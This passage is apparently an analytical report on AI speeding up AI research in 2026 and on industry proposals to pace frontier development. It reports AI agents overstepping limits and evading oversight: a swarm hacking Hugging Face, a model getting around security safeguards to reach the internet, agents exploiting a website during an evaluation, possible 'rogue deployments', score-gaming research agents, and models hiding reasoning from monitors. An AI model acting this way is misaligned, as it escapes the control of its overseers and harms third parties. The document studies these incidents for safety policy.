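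Anthropic's 26% can't be compared directly with the 12% of code changes at Google DeepMind that needed no human steering, because the two measures treat human involvement differently. If Claude leads a project and a person corrects it once, Anthropic could count the project as led by AI, while Google DeepMind would count its code among the 88% that needed people. The figures could therefore differ even if the two companies were working in exactly the same way.

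### What happened to the pace at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed-up at Anthropic independently. Its staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

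METR compared growth in a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models since October 2025 with growth over the previous year and a half. The best estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

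METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research, which requires a doubling in pace that seems likely to last. METR's central estimate is consistent with that decision, but the lower estimates are not.

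Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

Employees' own estimates are less reliable. In May, METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to assess the risk from automated research and found that it provided little evidence, partly because few people took part and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In a separate survey, METR distinguished between how much faster AI makes people and how much more valuable their work becomes. If a researcher uses AI to make charts that would have taken two days by hand, but that nobody would have made without AI, the researcher has nominally saved two days but gained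 very little.

Researchers also disagree about how much productivity gains speed up AI progress. Anthropic argued that its staff's productivity gains would have to be about ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, interprets this as a roughly 40-fold gain and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. If Redwood is right, a company could pass a trigger based on overall progress much earlier than its own calculations suggest.

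### Work with a score and work without one

Both alignment studies are what Carlsmith calls "number go up" research, because the agents had a clear measurement to improve.

Other alignment work has no such number. Someone has to decide whether a test for deception detects the kind of deception that matters, which faults a much more capable model might develop, and whether the evidence is good enough to go on to the next model. An agent could write a persuasive answer to any of these questions, but the answer couldn't be scored automatically.

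Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing good measures for agents to improve. They hope to avoid this bottleneck by solving weak-to-strong supervision in general, which would let people use tasks they can score to train models for tasks they can't. The failed test on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that a general solution is still some way off.

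They also question how much "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, matters. Agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, so it might be enough to try many ideas and keep what works. This argument is convincing when an experiment takes two hours, but much less so when it requires training a frontier model for months, or when the question is what a superintelligence would do with a real chance to take over.

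Some 2026 evidence concerns judgement, though most of it comes from outside alignment research. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article describes the test as picking a better step than the human, but the score as how often Claude matched the human's judgement. An AI that always agreed with a mediocre researcher would score perfectly on the second measure without ever picking a better step. Claude improved quickly on either measure, but choosing the next step within a project is easier than deciding which project is worth doing.

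When OpenAI sorted the work its researchers gave to agents into categories, it found that every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of agents' output. Agents also needed help with longer tasks. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures show how researchers used agents, and researchers may have kept the planning for themselves even where an agent could have done it.

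The research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work in November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on the group's capability index. Epoch AI studies trends in AI, so this was not a test of alignment research, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with excellent benchmark scores can do a researcher's whole job.

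### Has the trigger arrived?

Whether the time to slow down has come depends on whose trigger we use. Clymer wanted developers to change course once AI significantly sped up AI software research. If METR's central estimate is right, that has happened at Anthropic, though perhaps not at Google DeepMind.

Hobbhahn's turning point, AI that can replace a top researcher, has not clearly arrived anywhere. Leike's original goal of having AI do at least 99% of the tasks in alignment research is even further off. In 2023, he expected his team's automated researcher to be mostly finished by about mid-2026. By then, agents could handle a well-defined alignment problem from start to finish, but people still chose the problem and built the test.

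Someone who wants to save the slowdown until AI can do most alignment research would therefore keep waiting. The risk, as Cotra described it, is that AI becomes superb at AI research before it is good enough at safety research. The 2026 evidence is somewhat reassuring, because agents have also made real progress on alignment problems. But some of the most important alignment questions have no benchmarks, while capability research has plenty. If AI keeps improving fastest on work that can be scored, the gap between its capability research and its alignment research could widen during the wait.

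### Harder to check

AI work on alignment is useful only if people can trust the results, and there are signs that this is getting harder. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep up. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives people less to inspect.

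Many plans for using AI labour depend on that reasoning. Hobbhahn wanted it to stay honest and readable, and the slowdown in AI 2027 succeeds partly because researchers can read what Safer-1 is planning. If models stop writing down the important steps, people will have to rely more on studying models' inner workings or checking the finished research, both of which are harder.

METR has also examined the agents that companies use internally, after getting access in the first half of 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs by itself without people knowing. METR did not conclude that this had happened. But a company would assign agents like these to alignment research during a slowdown, so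 it would need good safeguards before using them on a large scale.

Safety research can go wrong in similar ways. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents tried to exploit its website during another organisation's alignment evaluation.

The tricks in Wen and colleagues' experiment were easier to deal with. They don't show that Claude was scheming, since an agent that was only trying to get a high score would do the same things. The researchers also found the agents' ideas fairly easy to understand, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports Leike's old argument that judging research is easier than doing it, at least for problems of this size.

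Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard for people to verify. They suggest also training agents to make their work understandable. Filan's worry about AI-written critiques applies here, because a model rewarded for explanations that people find clear may learn to write clear explanations of methods that don't work.

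## June to December 2026: AI companies call for a slowdown and begin to delay

While researchers were testing how much alignment work AI could do, AI companies began to ask for a slowdown. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, asking for an option to slow or pause AI development. By May, according to Fudan University, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from single digits before early 2025.

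An option like this doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, but it takes preparation. A company that stops will want to know whether its rivals have stopped too, and a government that orders a slowdown needs a way to check that companies obey.

At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its main passage, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), asks the US government to back work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence also backed the letter. The signers thought there was a real risk that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing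 down alone.

The 2023 open letter had asked developers to pause immediately for six months. The employees' letter asked for ways to slow or stop development later, and did not specify when to use them. This made it easy to sign for people with very different views on when that should be, some of whom may never agree that the time has come.

### An accident and a two-week pause

The swarm of agents that Amodei gives as an example of misalignment belonged to OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei describes the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

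In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, noted that the agents in the incident respected one boundary by not trying to trick people into giving them access. They broke others, and acted against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. He took this as an example of how training models by rewarding good behaviour can be brittle, since a model may not apply what it has learned to situations that the training didn't cover.

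Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and added security controls after the accident there. Carlsmith had expected direct evidence of danger to make people more willing to slow down, and it did in this case, but the pause was short and limited to OpenAI.

### Pachocki: slow down and build the researcher

In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards, and said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

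Monitoring worried him at least as much as alignment. OpenAI's main way to check whether alignment training has worked is to read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki gave three causes for the method's decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can no longer leave the reasoning entirely alone.
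- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

He thought researchers might be able to repair some of this, for example by combining written reasoning with signals from inside the model. But he expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the overall pace of AI progress.

Pachocki looked to AI labour for a long-term solution. He wrote that OpenAI's first priority was to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment, and find ways for people to remain part of the process. He doubted that people would soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply their training to new situations, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". OpenAI had decided against making its models better at mathematics research because it considered automated alignment research more urgent.

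This is close to the plan that Leike's Superalignment team had in 2023, but with a slowdown added. It still has the difficulty that a system that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too, and Pachocki was open about this. He said OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think greatly accelerating this research was the right thing for the field to do collectively. OpenAI was therefore working on the technology that would make a slowdown necessary, partly so that it could do useful work during one.

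He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people need capable AI for defence, both to find security holes and to stop agents that have gone out of control. He also thought there was only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available. But he called racing forward at all costs "absurd" given the stakes.

### Amodei: slow down and study the models

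Six days later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

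By "pacing" he did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access that employees have. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
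2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they used that time to advance alignment.

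He argues partly that a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He is clearly right about research on how large groups of capable agents go wrong together. Researchers could not have observed those failures in any 2023 model, and they can't test a fix for a problem that no model has yet. The alignment agents described earlier also needed capable models, both to do the research and as its subjects.

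The time could have been used in other ways. In 2023 Soares thought researchers had many years of work to catch up on with existing models. Much of what Amodei asked for in 2026 doesn't depend on capable models either. Companies could have let in outside evaluators three years earlier, and governments could have started work on the tools that the employees' letter requested. For the most part, people didn't write rules or train evaluators while development continued, although Amodei could correctly reply that none of this required a pause.

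Someone could also use the argument from better models to keep postponing a slowdown, because researchers will probably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026. Amodei avoids this because he also thinks the danger is less than a year away. But then the timing of the slowdown depends on the danger, and the value of current models is only a reason the time would not be wasted.

The two men agreed that the industry should slow down soon, but they had different plans in mind:

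| | Amodei | Pachocki |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Faster progress since the summer, and the Hugging Face incident | Alignment and monitoring are no longer good enough for scaling at full speed |
| Length | An extra year or two before critical levels of capability | Until developers share safety standards, with later scaling limited by confidence in safety |
| Use of the time | Studying current models to improve alignment, and public debate | Building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment, and better monitoring |
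| Main role of AI | Something to study | Something that does research |

Amodei's version could work even if AI never became good at alignment research. It needs models whose faults are worth studying, and such models exist. Pachocki's version depends much more on a system that OpenAI had not finished building, which gives him a reason to keep improving capabilities during the slowdown. The amount of improvement required is unclear, and it could be enough to cause the trouble he wants to avoid.

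### Quick agreement, then delays

By the evening of the day Amodei's essay appeared, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against the idea two days earlier. Neither the US nor the Chinese government took it up at that point. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

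In September, one of OpenAI's internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Altman and Brockman later described the delay as a pause in both training and evaluation, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record partly by saying that it had held back its model Claude Mythos for four months. According to Parekh, the US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June.

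If a company keeps a finished model off the market, outsiders can't misuse it, and the company loses revenue. But its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, as with Leike's plan in 2023, so a late slowdown has to restrict work inside the company.

### A limit on how well models predict text

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a trigger that all companies could measure. He wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning. This was more precise than anything in his September essay because it had both a starting point and a condition for continuing.

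The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. If a model gives the token (piece of text) that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is

−ln p

Averaging this over a long text gives the log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions. OpenAI has used the company's own unpublished code as the text since GPT-3.5, so that no model can have seen it in training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of the scores, which are easier to read as probabilities:

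| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A limit on perplexity is attractive because nobody has to predict which abilities will appear. Pachocki admitted that he didn't know what would come in the last range and that companies might not be testing for it, but a limit would stop them before they reached that range.

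Average loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, and smaller pieces are easier to predict. If two models each have a total loss of 300 on a passage, but one splits it into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second model seems far better than the first. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would solve this particular problem, and an outside body could give every company the same text.

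Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, raised the more serious objection on 4 December that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring results. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The whole difference came from training done after loss is measured.

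Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share this concern. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to reach fully automated AI research through later training alone. They also show how a company could cheat with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but would probably miss some subtler ones.

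Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party decides whether companies comply. They think that a flawed shared standard could be improved over time, and that even a limit with a loophole would slow progress somewhat.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Amodei's second essay on pacing came with actions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the main ones:

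- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months. More than 100 others were now moving, including several of its most senior leaders in capability research.
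- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and delayed pretraining by some weeks to reach it. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. OpenAI's two pauses, by contrast, both followed failures. Anthropic's delay came less than three weeks after it told regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research.

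The 14-day rule, the smallest of these measures, bars a new model from capability research for two weeks but allows it to do safety research. During that time, alignment researchers can use a better AI than capability researchers can. In Carlsmith's terms, this gives the safety feedback loop a short head start over the capabilities loop. The company still has to decide which research counts as safety and which as capabilities, and a method for training more reliable agents could plausibly count as either.

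Amodei wants the law to require a longer delay. He proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

Amodei presented the waiting period as a way to draw a line in the use of AI to develop AI, where there is no obvious one. Companies have used AI for years to make their chips run more efficiently or to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, an AI would build its successor without people intervening or understanding what it did, and that successor would do the same. Amodei thinks no company should do this. A waiting period only ensures that some time passes between each model and the next, so no one has to say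 exactly where the first kind of use becomes the second.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, one on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Altman said the limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore (2026), *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). This proposal resembles the ceiling in Plan A, but it would apply to systems beyond human level, and they don't say in the essay who would check that companies obey the limits.

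### How much time would this gain?

The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's measures and Amodei's proposal into its model of how AI progress speeds up once AI does AI research. Lifland reports how much they delay two milestones in the model. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best humans at AI research and so automates it fully. The second is "top-expert-dominating AI", which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

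| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | It applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to the first milestone and 4 weeks to the second |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | It starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to the first milestone and 3.5–5 months to the second |

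The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. All of them depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which even METR, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, could estimate only roughly.

The six-week delay sets the company back only two or three days, probably because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. When the company starts training in January, it can use everything they have learned since November, so the model is better than the one it would have trained six weeks earlier. The company mainly loses the help that the earlier model would have given.

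Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing the delay's commercial effect and Lifland its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. If they are right, delaying pretraining is an inefficient way to gain time, because a company loses six weeks in the race to postpone dangerous AI by less than one. But Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect and align one particular model, and the delay gives it the full six weeks to do that.

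Waiting periods do better because they slow the feedback loop. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures Project model, with superintelligence as the milestone, and finds that a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Because the model is the same, these results don't independently confirm Lifland's.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are so short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose a new model would make researchers 25% faster than the old one. In 14 days with the old model, they do as much work as they would have done in 11.2 days with the new one:

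14 / 1.25 = 11.2

The wait therefore sets them back only 2.8 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the wait sets them back seven days. A waiting period slows progress most when each model is much better than the last, which is when a slowdown is most needed. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The delays add up because every generation has to wait.

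Neither version comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days if the wait is 14 days long, but by only 2.1 days if it is 60. Even if the figure stayed at 2.1 days for longer waits, companies would have to hold back every new model for almost six months to gain one year. The agency Amodei proposed could order that, but that rule would be very different from the one he suggested starting with.

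The modelling may also overstate how much Amodei's legal rule would delay companies. Lifland assumed that the rule covered every small improvement, but it would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid waiting by releasing a series of updates, each too small to count.

### A year or two, or many years?

The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but thinks Amodei underestimates how much time the world needs. Lifland estimates that it needs many years, even after accounting for what he calls the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI.

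Part of the disagreement is about what counts as safe enough. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and two years of work would cut it to 8%. Amodei could fairly say that this greatly reduced the risk, while Lifland could still object that nobody should build superintelligence with an 8% chance of disaster. But in his second essay, Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". That target is much closer to Lifland's, but Amodei allows no more time to reach it.

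If automated researchers can do decades of useful alignment work in a year, Amodei's estimate may allow plenty of time. The 2026 experiments are only weak evidence that they can, because the problems tested had solutions that could be scored, but nobody has shown that the work needs a decade either.

Another difficulty is that, by Amodei's own figures, an extra year or two would use up the whole American lead over China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while seeking agreements with China, and his second essay welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. Lifland objects that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination, as if a slowdown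 within the United States could be enough.

A domestic slowdown might reduce the American lead less than it seems, because it would slow China too, as the draft roadmap for Plan C also noted. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and less to steal. This effect would shrink as the companies learned to do without copying.

Some critics reject pacing altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the only safe choice is to stop. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been fairer than 50. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement took off, so a 14-day wait for each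 would add up to 84 days.

Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever ceased to believe this.

### What should the rules restrict?

People who agree that companies should slow down disagree about what to limit. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model that reaches certain capability levels if safety and security have not kept up. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research and development.

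| Method | What it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | Training or using a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities | Nobody can yet measure the risk without disputed judgements |
| Cap on computing power for research | The experiments that make AI more capable | Inspectors have to distinguish capability research from safety research |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to build better ones | Research continues with the previous model |
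| Perplexity limit | Pretraining more capable models | Companies can improve models in later training |

Safety tests are the best targeted of these options, since they would slow a company down only when its model was too dangerous, but they also depend most on judgement. Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block models anyway, because the alternative is to trust each company to weigh the public's risks against its own benefits. But if slowing down requires proof of danger, companies and regulators may argue about the proof while development continues, whereas caps and waiting periods take effect without that argument.

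Each of these methods can produce an overhang. When a cap on computing power ended, companies could switch chips back to capability research. A waiting period leaves them with a stronger model than the one they are using. Under a perplexity limit, they could accumulate better algorithms, which someone might also leak or steal. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the earlier delay did good. Governments could avoid a burst by lifting the limits gradually. These arguments are a reason to write the rules for ending a slowdown before it begins.

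Other critics thought Amodei's rules would go too far. In August the investor David Sacks had accused him of wanting a "DMV" for AI, referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and have a reputation for bureaucracy. Kahn replied that many industries do well under safety regulation.

### Do the companies mean it?

Landymore mocked Altman's worries about the pace of AI, remarking that it was a pity nobody was in a position to do something about it. Others doubted whether Anthropic had slowed down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

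Kaplan's warning about perplexity limits makes this question harder to dismiss, because Anthropic could also shift its effort to reinforcement learning between November and January. Embedded evaluators could check whether it did by looking at how the company used the computing power it had set aside for pretraining.

The staff moves are better evidence of good faith. Taking more than 100 people, including senior leaders, away from capability work is a sacrifice and hard to fake, since so many employees would know. Another commenter thought someone would blow the whistle if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. But the number of people working on safety is weak evidence of where the company's AI labour goes, which was Cotra's main worry and will matter more as AI does more of the work.

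The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seemed to. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company had recently gone public and that its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss, although other news may have moved the price. It does not show that Anthropic acted to raise its share price. One sceptic noted that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office.

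Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a more basic criticism of Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Under this strategy, Anthropic adopts good safety practices, talented people join because of them, and other companies copy the practices to compete for staff. Amodei says this works best when Anthropic is ahead and to some extent when it is behind, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence to spread safety practices that he considers badly inadequate, and that it could spread many of them without leading.

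### Could one company do more alone?

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a reply to an essay by Scott Alexander, proposes a limited pause by a leading company. The company would stop capability research on terms that suited its own teams, and move those staff to alignment and products. If its rivals didn't follow, it would start training again. Opponents of a pause by a single company usually imagine a company that stops for good while its rivals carry on, which Irving calls the weakest version of the idea.

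This removes much of the usual objection, because the company risks only part of its lead. It is also simpler than an agreement, because nobody has to negotiate a definition of capability research that fits every company. But rivals know the pause may be short, so one that wants to win can wait for it to end.

Irving argues that getting companies to promise to pause if the others do is no easier than getting one to pause first. A company that pauses first only has to know what it is doing itself, but one that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing. Irving doubts that companies usually act on evidence of that kind.

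Anthropic's six-week delay has some of the features Irving describes. The company chose the terms, moved staff to safety, and can extend or end the delay. But it continued its smaller-scale research, so it stopped much less than Irving proposed. Its rivals had also said in September that they favoured pacing. The AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay slows the approach of dangerous AI by two or three days suggests that a rival could match this effect by giving up little.
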